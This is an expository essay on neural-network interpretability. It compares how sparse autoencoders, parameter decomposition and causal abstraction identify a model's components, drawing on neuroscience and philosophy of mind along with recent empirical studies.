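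The latents that helped were mostly those with a cosine similarity below 0.7 to every latent in the smaller dictionary. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones.) Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 were below 0.7 when compared with the smallest. One of these responded to the phrase "make sure", and its closest match in the smallest dictionary had a similarity of about 0.3. Where this latent was active, error rose by 0.589 in the smaller autoencoder and by 0.293 in the larger one. The smallest dictionary was therefore incomplete as well as coarser.

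To test whether latents are atomic, the researchers trained another sparse autoencoder on the directions of 49,152 latents, treating those directions as activations. This "meta-autoencoder" had 2,304 latents and used about four of them to represent each direction. A latent for Albert Einstein divided into parts for science, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. Given descriptions of a latent's parts, a language model picked the correct latent from five candidates 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

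The result for completeness is more convincing than the one for atomicity. The parts explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, and even a perfect division of the Einstein vector wouldn't show that the model uses the parts separately. The storage cell for facts about Carla and Tom set off two circuits at 6 volts without containing a part for each. Conversely, a later layer might respond to the Einstein direction as a whole, which would make it atomic for that layer even if it can be written as a sum. To find out, researchers would have to change the "German" part and see whether the model's answers about Einstein's language changed while those about his profession stayed the same.

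Leask and colleagues recommend choosing a dictionary size to suit the task and are unsure whether canonical units exist. But a dictionary's usefulness for a task such as detecting harmful requests is little evidence of which divisions the model itself makes.

### Same model, same data, different features

Two autoencoders of the same size can also learn different features, so dictionary size is not the only problem. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two autoencoders with 32,768 latents each on an MLP layer of Pythia 160M, a small open model. They used the same eight billion tokens in the same order for both and changed only the random seed, which determines the initial weights.

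The latents have no fixed order, so the researchers used an algorithm to pair the latents in the two dictionaries one-to-one, making the average similarity as high as possible. They did this separately for the encoder and decoder vectors. A latent counted as shared only if it had the same partner both times and a similarity of at least 0.7 in each. By this standard, 42% of the latents were shared. In dictionaries of about 131,000 latents for Meta's Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. When they compared nine seeds for Pythia, on average about 35% of a dictionary's latents still appeared in none of the other eight.

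Many of the unshared latents had clear meanings, which suggests that they are not all noise, although they were harder to explain on average. One latent responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1 for predicting where the latent would be active. Its partner in the other dictionary responded to short strings of letters inside longer words, and the two latents had a similarity of only 0.10.

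The 30% overlap depends on how the autoencoders are built and trained. Longer training increased it and larger dictionaries reduced it. Autoencoders that penalise the sum of the strengths overlapped more than TopK ones, and earlier studies had found over 90% agreement between smaller dictionaries of the first kind for GPT-2. The model and its activations were identical in every comparison, so none of the disagreement can come from the model. At least some of what distinguishes one latent from another must therefore come from the autoencoder.

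This disagreement between two dictionaries for the same model is also more troubling than a disagreement between models would be. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) distinguishes a strong claim of universality, that all models converge on the same basic features, from a weak one, that models with similar tasks, data and architectures develop similar features. Either claim could be false even if each model had its own definite set of features. When two dictionaries for one model disagree, it is doubtful whether the method can find that set.

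*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) offers a partial defence by showing that autoencoders with different seeds can recover the same subspaces, such as lines or planes through the origin, even if they don't recover the same latents. Similarly, two surveyors can agree on a field's position but measure it along different axes, one using north and east and the other north-east and north-west. If the autoencoders disagree in this way, they have found something real about the model, but the individual latents are partly conventional. The paper also builds dictionaries from latents that recur across seeds, and finds that dictionaries with more stable latents tend to explain more of the activations. Reproducible latents may therefore not require poorer reconstruction. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) penalises large weights during training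 to make latents more reproducible.

Other recent work is less encouraging. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) argues that an autoencoder's functional behaviour doesn't guarantee that its features are reproducible. We should expect this if reconstruction is the main test of behaviour, because two sets of axes can describe the same plane equally well. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) reports that latents can still be polysemantic and redundant in ways that standard evaluations don't detect. Barez and colleagues now recommend treating latents as one valid approximate decomposition rather than as the model's true features.

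### Must different contents have different parts?

All these studies assume that an activation divides into parts with different contents, and disagree about which parts they are. The philosopher Daniel Burnston questions a version of that assumption about brains. Burnston, in *Contents, Vehicles, and Complex Data Analysis in Neuroscience*, attributes to Nicholas Shea and many neuroscientists a view he calls "algorithmic homuncularism", which combines two commitments:

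- Injective mapping: each content in the algorithm that explains a capacity has its own vehicle, a physical part of the system distinct from the vehicles of the other contents.
- Causal isomorphism: each step of the algorithm corresponds to a causal relation between those vehicles.

This goes further than homuncular explanation in general, which can assign a job to a subsystem without locating any contents. Block's multiplier meets both commitments because each number has its own register and each step of the program is a causal process involving the registers.

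Burnston's main counterexample is a 2013 experiment by Valerio Mante and colleagues. Monkeys watched moving coloured dots, and a cue told them whether to judge the main direction of movement or the main colour. They answered by looking left or right. The researchers recorded from cells in the prefrontal cortex and found that most responded to a mixture of the motion, the colour, the cue and the eventual choice. They used principal components analysis, which finds the directions in which the population's activity varies most, and looked within these for an axis corresponding to each variable. Both motion and colour affected the population in every trial, but only the one the cue had made relevant pushed it towards a choice.

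Shea explains this with one vehicle for the cue and another that varies in two ways, with motion and with colour. Burnston asks why we shouldn't count two vehicles for the inputs, or a single vehicle that varies in three ways. He argues that nothing in the data favours one count, because the variables can be told apart only in the activity of the whole population. Dividing the process into stages doesn't settle the count either, because every state of the population has a value on all the axes, so the population never represents the inputs before it represents the choice.

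Mixed cells refute injective mapping if a "part" has to be a group of cells, but not if it can be a direction. Suppose one cell's activity equals motion plus colour, and another's equals motion minus colour. Neither cell represents motion alone. If motion is 3 and colour is 1, the cells have the values 4 and 2. A later mechanism that adds these values gets 6, which is twice the motion, and it would get 6 whatever the colour was. One that subtracts the second value from the first gets twice the colour. The same cells represent motion and colour along different directions, so a later mechanism can respond to either one without the other.

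Burnston's own proposal allows something similar. He holds that a system has distinct vehicles for several contents if variation in each has a distinct effect on the system's dynamics and those effects enable it to perform its task. Superposition would satisfy this definition wherever later layers respond to different directions separately. His disagreement with algorithmic homuncularism is then mainly about causal isomorphism, and his stronger example on that point involves choices between rewards. The activity of some cells in the orbitofrontal cortex correlates with the value of the option an animal chooses, and according to one theory, they compute this value from the activity of other cells. When Laurence Hunt and colleagues took into account how quickly the whole population's activity rose, the correlation disappeared. The supposed component was probably a by-product of that rise, which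 is faster when the options are valuable. A latent with a good label could also be a by-product, which is a reason to intervene on it before using it in an explanation.

Kinsey (2022), in *A Defense of Algorithmic Homuncularism*, defends explaining the disputed data as a sequence of computations. He argues that reducing population activity to a few dimensions doesn't count against locating distinct contents in distinct components. One reason to agree is that principal components analysis gives axes for the whole population whatever recordings researchers apply it to, even recordings from two separate groups of cells with different jobs, so the analysis alone can't show that the population has no parts. Burnston's better evidence, which doesn't depend on the analysis, is that individual cells respond to several variables.

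Processing is also easier to divide into stages in a transformer than in the prefrontal cortex. Within a single pass through the network, later layers cannot affect earlier ones, so content that first appears in layer 10 cannot have helped produce content in layer 5.

### A count that lies on a curve

A case in a language model tests both commitments with much better access to the internal states. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2025) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in fixed-width text. The model has to count the characters in the current line, compare the count with the width of earlier lines, and determine whether the next word fits. In one prompt, the limit was 50 characters, the line already had 42, and the next word, "aluminum", needed ten including the space and full stop, so the model should start a new line.

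Using a dictionary of ten million latents from a relative of the sparse autoencoder, the researchers found ten that respond to the character count. Each is active over a range of counts, such as about 35 to 55 characters for one and about 45 to 65 for another. They then averaged the residual stream for each count from 1 to 150. The 150 averages form a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of their variation. The ten latents' directions lie at intervals along this curve, and mixtures of two or three neighbouring directions reproduce it closely. Removing these six dimensions had a large effect only when the next token was a line break. Replacing the average for 42 characters with the average for another count, within these dimensions alone, changed whether the model broke the line.

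One reason the model doesn't represent counts along a single direction, with a longer vector for a higher count, is that attention heads compare vectors by multiplying them. With a single direction, comparing a count of 42 with a width of 50 would give 2,100, but so would comparing a count of 21 with a width of 100, even though the first line of text has 8 characters left and the second has 79. If the counts lie on a curve, a head can rotate them so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width, which makes the match strongest near the end of the line. Some of the model's heads do this. In the residual stream, the vectors for counts and widths have a similarity of at most about 0.25, but after one head's query and key matrices transform them, the best matches come close to 1. Several such heads work with different offsets, because one alone couldn't distinguish 5 remaining characters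 from 17.

Here the model uses relations between vectors as well as the vectors themselves. Mallory, in *Formats of representation in large language models*, argues that transformers have several kinds of vehicle, including directions and the distances between activations. In his view, a relation between vehicles represents something only if the system has an operation that exploits it, and attention provides one. A list that gave each of the ten latents one label would leave out their order and spacing along the curve, which the attention heads exploit.

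Both of Burnston's commitments hold up better here than in the monkeys' brains, if we choose the right parts. Character count, line width and characters remaining each have their own curve, and the model computes the third from the first two. At a late layer, the characters remaining and the length of the next word lie in nearly perpendicular subspaces, so a flat boundary can separate cases where the word fits from cases where it doesn't. These representations are distinct vehicles connected by causal steps, as algorithmic homuncularism requires. But no single attention head does the counting. In the first layer, each head's output lies roughly along a straight line, and only the sum of several outputs is curved.

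Character count in the model can be described as one curve or as ten latents. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues treat the two descriptions as equivalent, but say that splitting a mechanism into many latents imposes a "complexity tax" on the explanation. The curve is simpler, but it is hard to find unless a researcher already knows which quantity to look for. They first tested for quantities they chose themselves, without the dictionary, and made little progress. In hindsight, the model did not represent some of those quantities cleanly. They found the right ones through the latents. The ten latents recurred in dictionaries of different sizes, although some split further by line width.

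If "component" means a unit that the rest of the model responds to, one curve is a better candidate than ten separate latents for the heads that detect the end of a line. These heads apply the same rotation to every count, and nothing in the evidence suggests that they respond differently at the boundary between two latents. The ten latents belong together because of how the heads' query and key matrices act on them, and training a dictionary only to reconstruct activations does not use those weights.

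## Components found in the weights by causal necessity

Parameter decomposition looks for components in a network's weights rather than in its activations. It writes the weights as a sum of parts, called parameter components, and tests the parts by removing them. The network uses a part on a given input if removing that part changes the output. This test doesn't depend on what the part represents or on what the states that engage it have in common, so parameter decomposition is an attempt to find components by causal role alone.

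Dan Braun and colleagues proposed the first method of this kind in 2025. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) lists the method's three requirements. The components must add up to the original weights, the network must need as few of them as possible on any one input, and each component must be simple.

### Two divisions of the same weights

Suppose a layer takes two numbers and doubles both. We can divide its weight matrix in at least two ways:

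$$\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

Call the two pieces in the middle straight and the two on the right diagonal. They contribute as follows:

| Input | Layer's output | From the straight pieces | From the diagonal pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (2, 0) | (2, 0) and (0, 0) | (1, 1) and (1, −1) |
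| (0, 1) | (0, 2) | (0, 0) and (0, 2) | (1, 1) and (−1, 1) |
| (1, 1) | (2, 2) | (2, 0) and (0, 2) | (2, 2) and (0, 0) |
| (1, −1) | (2, −2) | (2, 0) and (0, −2) | (0, 0) and (2, −2) |

On the input (1, 0), one straight piece contributes nothing, so we can remove all or half of it without effect. Both diagonal pieces are necessary, because neither gives the right answer alone. If each input has only one nonzero number, as in the first two rows, the straight division needs one piece per input and the diagonal division needs two. Parameter decomposition would then select the straight pieces, whatever the two numbers stand for.

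All four pieces are rank-one matrices, so each is a product of two vectors, $u v^\top$. Each piece takes the dot product of its input with *v* and multiplies *u* by the result. The first straight piece, for example, has *v* = (1, 0) and *u* = (2, 0).

### From estimated importance to random removal

In Braun's original method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, every component is a full set of weights, as large as the network itself. Training repeats these steps:

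1. Run the network on an input and use gradients, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes, to estimate each component's importance.
2. Add up the *k* most important components and run the network again with only those.
3. Adjust the components so that this second output matches the first, all the components together sum to the original weights, and each component's matrices have low rank.

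The method needs a lot of memory, and the user has to choose *k* without knowing how many components the network uses. Gradients are also poor estimates of the effect of removing a component, because they measure the effect of tiny changes and removal is a large one.

Stochastic parameter decomposition avoids these problems. It divides each weight matrix $W^l$ into rank-one pieces, which Bushnaq and colleagues call subcomponents:

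$$W^l \approx \sum_c u^l_c (v^l_c)^\top$$

There can be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, which leaves room for superposition. A second network, trained alongside the pieces, predicts a causal importance *g* between 0 and 1 for every piece on every input. A piece with *g* = 0 should be removable by any amount, and one with *g* = 1 has to stay whole. Each piece is then multiplied by a mask:

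$$m_c = g_c + (1-g_c)\,r_c, \qquad r_c \in [0,1]$$

The network must give roughly the same output for every possible choice of the numbers $r_c$. Since nobody can check infinitely many choices, training draws the numbers at random and penalises any difference from the original output. It also penalises the sum of $|g_c|^p$ over all the pieces, where *p* is a positive constant. Otherwise, the second network could avoid errors by rating every piece as important all the time.

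Removing all the unimportant pieces at once would be a much easier test to pass than removing any combination of them. Suppose one piece adds 5 to an output and another subtracts 5. Removing both changes nothing, but removing only one leaves an error of 5, so both count as important under the stricter test. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) gives a more serious reason for strictness. Someone could invent a separate component for every training text, choose its weights to reproduce the network's output on that text, and rate it as unimportant on all others. This lookup table would pass the easier test, even though it could be built without looking inside the network. It would fail the stricter test because any components left in from other texts would interfere with the output.

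Even the stricter test requires only that the important pieces be sufficient, whatever happens to the rest. It doesn't establish that each important piece is necessary. Suppose two pieces each contribute 1 to a total that a later layer caps at 1. The network can lose either piece without changing its output, but not both. The test is satisfied if we rate either one as important and the other as unimportant. In the 2025 paper, Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that, because networks can repair themselves, the output may not depend on a piece that their method rates as important.

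### Searching for the worst combination

Random removal can miss combinations that do a lot of damage. Suppose a hundred pieces are rated unimportant, and fifty of them each add 0.1 to some output while the other fifty each subtract 0.1. With random masks, most contributions cancel and the typical error is about 0.3. If we keep the first fifty and remove the others, the error is 5.

Adversarial parameter decomposition, the 2026 method, therefore also searches for the worst masks by repeatedly adjusting the numbers $r_c$ in the direction that most increases the error. Bushnaq and colleagues found that decompositions trained without this search performed worse than chance under some combinations of removals.

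But a decomposition that survives every such search might be impossible to find. In a network with superposition, idle circuits still add a little noise, which normally cancels out. An unrestricted search could keep all the positive noise and remove all the negative noise, as in the example with a hundred pieces, and so make every idle circuit look important. When evaluating a decomposition, the researchers therefore apply the same choice of $r_c$ to a whole batch of texts, which makes the noise in any one text harder to exploit.

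The full training objective has five terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \beta_1\mathcal{L}_{\text{adversarial}} + \beta_2\mathcal{L}_{\text{random}} + \beta_3\mathcal{L}_{\text{importance}} + \beta_4\mathcal{L}_{\text{frequency}} + \beta_5\mathcal{L}_{\Delta}$$

The first two terms measure how far the output changes under the worst masks found and under random masks. The third is the penalty on importance. The last penalises Δ, the difference between the original weights and the sum of the pieces, which the method treats as an extra piece that must always be removable. The frequency term is new, and discourages pieces that the network needs too often:

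$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{frequency}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_c s_c \log_2(1+s_c)$$

Here *N* is the number of token positions in the batch, and $s_c$ is the sum of $|g_c|^p$ over those positions, which is roughly the number of positions where piece *c* is needed. Before dividing by *N*, a piece needed at four positions adds $4\log_2 5$, or about 9.3, to the penalty. Two pieces, each needed at two positions, together add about 6.3, so training favours splitting the first piece if its uses can be separated.

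### Results for a small language model

The researchers tested the method on a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters, which they had trained themselves. They allowed 38,912 pieces for its 24 attention and MLP matrices, and about 10,000 of those pieces came into use. An average of 205 pieces, or 2.1% of those in use, had some importance at each position in a text.

They then measured how well the model predicts text with different pieces in place. A lower prediction error is better, and the last column shows how much of its training the original model had needed to do equally well:

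| Pieces in place | Prediction error | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces, without Δ | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant pieces scaled at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only pieces with some importance | 2.94 | 12% |

The pieces nearly reproduce the original model when all of them are present, but the few hundred that supposedly matter on a given input perform like a model with much less training. The stricter requirement also fails if the search for bad masks runs long enough, which means that some combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces matter a great deal. The divergence from the original output, where 0 means no difference, was 0.83 after 20 search steps, 3.8 after 80 and 25 after 160.

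The paper claims that parameter decomposition achieves a better trade-off between accuracy and sparsity than transcoders, which are networks trained to imitate MLP layers using a few active latents at a time. At equal sparsity, parameter decomposition degraded the model's predictions less under three ways of counting active items. But parameter decomposition had been trained to match the model's final output, whereas the transcoders had been trained to match each layer's activations. When the researchers gave all the methods the same objective, the advantage disappeared, although the transcoders did worse when tested on objectives they hadn't been trained for.

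The claim that the pieces are "highly interpretable" also needs qualifying. The researchers tested it by asking a language model to find the one text in a group that did not activate a given piece. After they discarded importance values of 0.1 or less, the pieces scored about as well as ordinary transcoders and better than transcoders trained on the final output.

The evidence about feature splitting, in which larger dictionaries divide latents more finely, is stronger. The researchers repeated the decomposition with half to four times the original number of available pieces. Each run used 6,500 to 7,000 of them, while the number of transcoder latents in use rose almost in proportion to dictionary size. The stricter test explains the difference, because if training split a mechanism into many specialised pieces, some masks would restore the ones rated as unimportant and make the output too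 large. A constant number of pieces doesn't by itself show that each run found the same ones, but it does remove one way dictionary size can determine the components.

### Components that cross attention heads

Parameter decomposition doesn't have to follow the division into attention heads, because a piece of a layer's query or key matrix can have weights in every head. Most of the query and key pieces in the second layer do, but Bushnaq and colleagues call this weak evidence that the pieces' computations span several heads.

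The evidence is better for one behaviour, attention to the previous token. It depends mainly on a query piece that was important on 96.7% of tokens and a key piece that was important on 99.8%. Removing the query piece sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended strongly to them, and removing any other query piece had no visible effect. We would count several previous-token heads here if we defined components by location, but one mechanism shared by several heads if we defined them by causal role.

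Another query piece is concentrated in one head, with a smaller share in a second. It responds to most linking verbs, such as "is" and "seems", but usually matters only after words like "it" or "there". This is because a query can affect attention only if it matches a key, and the keys that match this one respond to those words. The piece's causal role therefore depends on the surrounding text as well as on its own activity, which can be much the same in "she is" and "it is" even though the piece is important only in the second.

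### Circuits of 150 pieces and circuits of six

The researchers also looked for the pieces behind individual predictions. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. They calculated new importance values for this prediction, still requiring it to survive both random and adversarial removal of pieces, and 150 pieces remained. One of the two strongest routes to "her" carries information about female gender from "princess" to "lost" through attention in the last layer. Removing the final piece of this route makes "his" the most likely word. The other route runs from "lost" through an MLP layer and makes a pronoun more likely.

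When the researchers dropped the robustness requirement and removed all the other pieces at once, six pieces were enough. With only these six, the probability of "her" was 0.895, higher than in the whole model. But under the worst masks the researchers found for the remaining pieces, it fell below 0.0005, compared with 0.443 for the 150-piece circuit. The six can produce "her", but they don't suppress the routes to other words. The researchers suspect that many published circuits have the same weakness, because most circuit tests remove everything else in one particular way.

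For "The prince lost", 160 pieces remained, including 95 of the first circuit's 150 pieces at the same positions. A six-piece version was again enough to predict "his". Those six pieces still produced "his" when run on the sentence about the princess, which suggests that the model predicts the male pronoun by default.

Their other example is the text "< u , v", after which the model gives ">" a probability of 0.547. The circuit for this prediction has 158 pieces. Removing the third layer's attention output pieces at "v" reduced the probability of ">" to 0.02 but raised that of ")" from 0.079 to 0.279. The model evidently kept the information that a closing bracket was due but lost the information about which kind. By looking at which wrong answers replaced the right one, the researchers learned something more specific than that these pieces help to close brackets.

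These circuits are still far from complete explanations. The connections between pieces are estimated from gradients, which can be misleading for large changes. They show how strongly one piece affects another, but not how. The researchers also did not try to interpret all 150 pieces in the pronoun circuit.

The researchers also edited the model by hand to change how it completes emoticons. They chose a piece that responds to the start of an emoticon, such as a colon, and replaced its output vector *u* with one that favours the letter "o". The model then tended to produce a surprised face. This shows that they could use a piece's causal role to predict the effect of changing it, but they acknowledge that the example was favourable because the model had a few pieces devoted to emoticons. A standard fine-tuning method trained on 947 examples achieved the same effect and disturbed other predictions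 less than the manual edit did. With only ten examples, it disturbed predictions less near the emoticons but more in other text.

### Where form and meaning come back in

Causal necessity can't divide a network by itself. The whole network, counted as one component, sums to the original weights and is the only component needed on any input. Bushnaq and colleagues mention this case to explain why they also require simplicity, which restricts the form of the states that a component can respond to. A rank-one piece responds only to how far an activation points along *v*. Two activations that agree in this respect have the same effect on the piece, however much they differ otherwise, so they share a syntactic property in the weaker sense. The necessity test is therefore applied only to pieces that respond to this kind of property, although the test itself sets no condition on form.

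The rank-one constraint still allowed some pieces to serve two unrelated computations, one when the activation pointed along *v* and another when it pointed the opposite way. The frequency penalty should split such pieces. According to the paper's statement of contributions, Lee Sharkey's observation that pieces had two meanings partly motivated the penalty, although the penalty's formula doesn't refer to meaning. The researchers also say they have no general measure of how simple a component's computation is.

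The components also depend on the data, even if the layer's weights and the test stay the same. If the doubling layer received only inputs like (1, 1) and (1, −1), as in the last two rows of the table, its components would be the diagonal pieces, because only one of them would be needed for each input. The researchers suggest that people could save time by decomposing a model on a narrower set of texts. Anyone who chose legal or medical texts for this purpose would be using their content to decide which components to look for, even though the training objective doesn't include it.

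Content and form matter less directly when the researchers group rank-one pieces into larger components. They prefer groups that give a short description of which components are in use, and a constant α sets the cost of making each group more complex. For two pieces that are needed equally often, their method favours a merger if

$$\alpha < \frac{q}{1-q}\cdot\frac{\log_2 k}{2}$$

where *k* is the number of components and *q* is the probability that one piece is needed given that the other is. With 10,000 components, two pieces that go together half the time count as one component if α is below about 6.6 and as two if it is above. If they go together 90% of the time, the threshold is about 60. The researchers did not tune α carefully and rarely relied on the groups. Their method also compares pieces only at the same position in a text. It could therefore fail to group the query and key pieces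 of an induction head, which do their work at different positions.

A language model explicitly assigns each piece a meaning by writing a label of about eight words, based on up to 30 examples of texts in which the piece matters and on statistics about nearby tokens. Some labels leave out what a piece mainly responds to. Two query pieces, for example, mostly respond to tokens near the start of a text, but their labels don't mention this. A causally necessary piece also may not have a single meaning. One piece on the route from "princess" to "her" responds to female names and to texts about women, but also to scientific writing. The experiments show that the route affects the pronoun, but the researchers also had to read the examples to say that it carries information about gender.

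Bushnaq and colleagues describe components that meet all their requirements as strong candidates for a network's "ground truth" mechanisms. They add in a footnote that this requires first accepting the philosophical claim that such mechanisms exist in non-toy networks. Earlier successes on toy models give that claim limited support, since most of those models had mechanisms researchers could work out in advance. For instance, when the stochastic method was applied to a five-column matrix, it recovered the five columns and left the weights of its spare pieces close to zero.

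Even toy models have caused disagreement, including one with 50 neurons that computes a separate function of each of 100 inputs. Braun's original method divided its output matrix into roughly one component per input. The stochastic method found 50 pieces that the network needs together on every input, and Bushnaq and colleagues counted these as a single component. They had been unsure beforehand which answer was right, and they blamed the earlier result on a bad choice of *k*. Their own method also split the matrix into about 100 pieces when they set its penalty on importance too high, but they rejected that division because it reproduced the network's output badly.

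That check is less conclusive in the language model, because the researchers have no independent list of its mechanisms and do not know how much robustness to demand. They suggest requiring a decomposition to hold up under the removals that people would realistically make when studying or editing the model. They also assume that a network doesn't use all its mechanisms on every input. The figure of 205 pieces per position seems to give this assumption only limited support, because the decomposition is trained to keep that number low, and those pieces alone predict text only as well as the original model did after 12% of its training.

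## Components defined by an algorithm, and the problem of too many decompositions

In causal abstraction, a researcher proposes an algorithm that might explain a network's behaviour, then looks for parts of the network that play the roles of the algorithm's variables. This reverses the order of parameter decomposition, in which researchers divide the network first and then work out what the pieces compute. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) uses causal abstraction to define what it takes for a system, such as a brain or a neural network, to implement an algorithm. This definition makes precise the idea that a component is whatever has a certain causal role.

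### Matching a network to an algorithm

The definition treats both the network and the algorithm as causal models. A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule that computes its value from the values of others. An intervention overrides some of these rules, for example by fixing a variable at 1.

Their main example is an algorithm that compares two pairs of items. It has four inputs, $A_1$ to $A_4$, each 0 or 1, and three same-or-different gates. Gate $B_1$ gives 1 if $A_1$ and $A_2$ are the same and 0 if they differ, and $B_2$ does this for $A_3$ and $A_4$. The last gate, $C$, compares $B_1$ and $B_2$ in the same way, so it gives 1 if both pairs match or neither does.

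Let $\mathcal{L}$ be the network (the low-level model) and $\mathcal{H}$ the algorithm (the high-level one). The two match if, for every permitted intervention $i$ on the network,

$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{L}_i)) = \mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)})$$

"Run" gives the values of all of a model's variables after the computation finishes. The function $\tau$ translates the network's values into values of the algorithm's variables, and $\omega$ translates interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. Intervening on the network, running it and translating the resulting values with $\tau$ must give the same result as translating the intervention with $\omega$ and running the algorithm with that translated intervention.

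In the simplest kind of match, a constructive abstraction, each variable of the algorithm corresponds to a separate group of neurons. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) shows that every such match breaks down into three operations: ignoring some neurons, merging others into a single variable, and merging several values into one. Merging values can improve an explanation. If a bird pecks at anything red, saying that it pecked because the target was crimson is misleading, since it would also have pecked at a scarlet target.

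### Three gates in a small network

Geiger, Harding and Icard built a network by hand that implements the three gates. It has four inputs, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output. Every neuron applies the function ReLU, which turns negative numbers into 0. The first hidden layer computes

$$h_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2),\quad h_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-x_1),\quad h_3=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_3-x_4),\quad h_4=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_4-x_3)$$

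If we write $p$ for $h_1+h_2$ and $q$ for $h_3+h_4$, the second hidden layer holds $\mathrm{ReLU}(p-q)$, $\mathrm{ReLU}(q-p)$, $p$ and $q$. The output is

$$y=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(p-q)+\mathrm{ReLU}(q-p)-0.99\,p-0.99\,q\big)$$

If the last two weights were +0.99 instead of −0.99, the output would be 1.98 when both pairs differ, and the network would wrongly distinguish two pairs that have the same relation.

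Gate $B_1$ corresponds to the first two neurons of the first hidden layer, and $B_2$ corresponds to the other two. Both gates are 1 if their two neurons have the same value and 0 otherwise. $C$ is 1 if $y$ is 0, and 0 if $y$ is positive. The second hidden layer doesn't correspond to anything in the algorithm.

The table follows the input (1, 0, 1, 1), in which the first pair differs and the second matches. The last column shows the same input after an interchange intervention sets $h_3$ and $h_4$ to the values they take on (0, 0, 0, 1), where the second pair differs.

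| Stage | No intervention | $h_3$ and $h_4$ replaced |
|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0, 1) |
| Translated into $B_1$, $B_2$ | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Second hidden layer | (1, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 1, 1) |
| Output $y$ | 0.01 | 0 |
| Translated into $C$ | 0 | 1 |
| $C$ in the algorithm | 0 | 1 |

In the algorithm, the corresponding intervention sets $B_2$ to 0. Both gates are then 0, so $C$ becomes 1, as it does in the network.

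The match holds only for states that inputs can produce. No input makes $h_3$ and $h_4$ both 1, but suppose we force them to be 1 on an input whose first pair matches. Because $h_3$ and $h_4$ are equal, $B_2$ is 1 by the rule above, so $C$ should be 1. But $p$ is now 0 and $q$ is 2, so $y$ is 0.02, which translates to $C = 0$. Under constructive abstraction, this does not count as a failure, because the translation is undefined for states that no input produces.

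### Variables that appear only after a rotation

Trained networks are seldom this tidy. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate the difficulty with two neurons that together determine whether both inputs are 1:

$$h_1 = 0.94x_1 - 0.34x_2,\qquad h_2 = 0.34x_1 + 0.94x_2$$

These are the two inputs rotated by 20 degrees. The network outputs "true" if $h_1+h_2$ is more than 1.8, which happens only for the input (1, 1).

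Suppose we think $h_1$ stores the first input and $h_2$ the second. To test this, we run the network on (0, 1) but give $h_1$ its value from (1, 1). If each neuron stored one input, the network would now have two 1s and output "true". Instead, it adds 0.60 and 0.94 and outputs "false". But if we first rotate the activations back by 20 degrees, the two coordinates are $x_1$ and $x_2$. We can then replace the first with 1 and rotate forward again, which gives 0.60 and 1.28. Their sum is 1.88, so the network outputs "true". The network does have a separate state for each input, but each state is spread over both neurons.

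In larger networks, nobody knows the right rotation in advance. Geiger, Wu and colleagues find it by gradient descent, adjusting the rotation until exchanging certain coordinates changes the output as the algorithm predicts. They measure success by interchange intervention accuracy, the proportion of interchange interventions that have the same effect on the network as on the algorithm. Perfect scores are unusual, so *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes research on large models as a search for approximate causal abstractions.

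The researchers trained a small network on hierarchical equality, a task psychologists use to test whether children and animals can compare relations. The network receives two pairs of objects and has to classify whether the pairs have the same relation, with the objects either matching in both pairs or differing in both. The three-gate algorithm solves this task, and after a learned rotation the network matched it on 100% of interchange interventions. Without a rotation, the researchers could not find groups of neurons that corresponded to the gates.

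A second experiment shows that a perfect score does not always settle what a component represents. A language model had to judge whether one sentence entails another when the two differ in a single word, such as "dog" and "mammal". The researchers again found a 100% match, with an algorithm in which one variable records whether the first word entails the second. But they could divide the corresponding state into two parts, one for each word. The state had the causal role of a judgement about entailment, but it actually recorded which two words were present. The researchers could not divide the states for "same" and "different" in the first experiment this way.

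A rotation is an example of what Geiger, Harding and Icard call a translation, a one-to-one redescription of a system in new variables. On their definition, a system implements an algorithm if the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of some translation of the system. An alignment map therefore combines a translation with rules for reading off each variable's value. The definition must also include a rule for which translations are allowed.

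They show why this matters with a second circuit for comparing two pairs. Gate $D_1$ compares the first pair, as before. Gate $D_2$ computes the final answer directly from all four inputs, and the output copies it. Let $B_1$ be $D_1$, and $B_2$ be 1 if $D_1$ equals $D_2$ and 0 otherwise. On the input (1, 0, 1, 1), both $D_1$ and $D_2$ are 0, so $B_2$ is 1, which is correct because the second pair matches. $B_2$ is also correct for every other input. The translation is one-to-one, so if we allow every translation, this circuit also implements the three-gate algorithm by the definition.

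Yet no gate in the circuit compares the second pair by itself, and that comparison happens in the translation. This makes the interventions strange too. To set $B_1$ to 1, we would have to fix $D_1$ at 1 and also rebuild $D_2$ so that it compares only the second pair.

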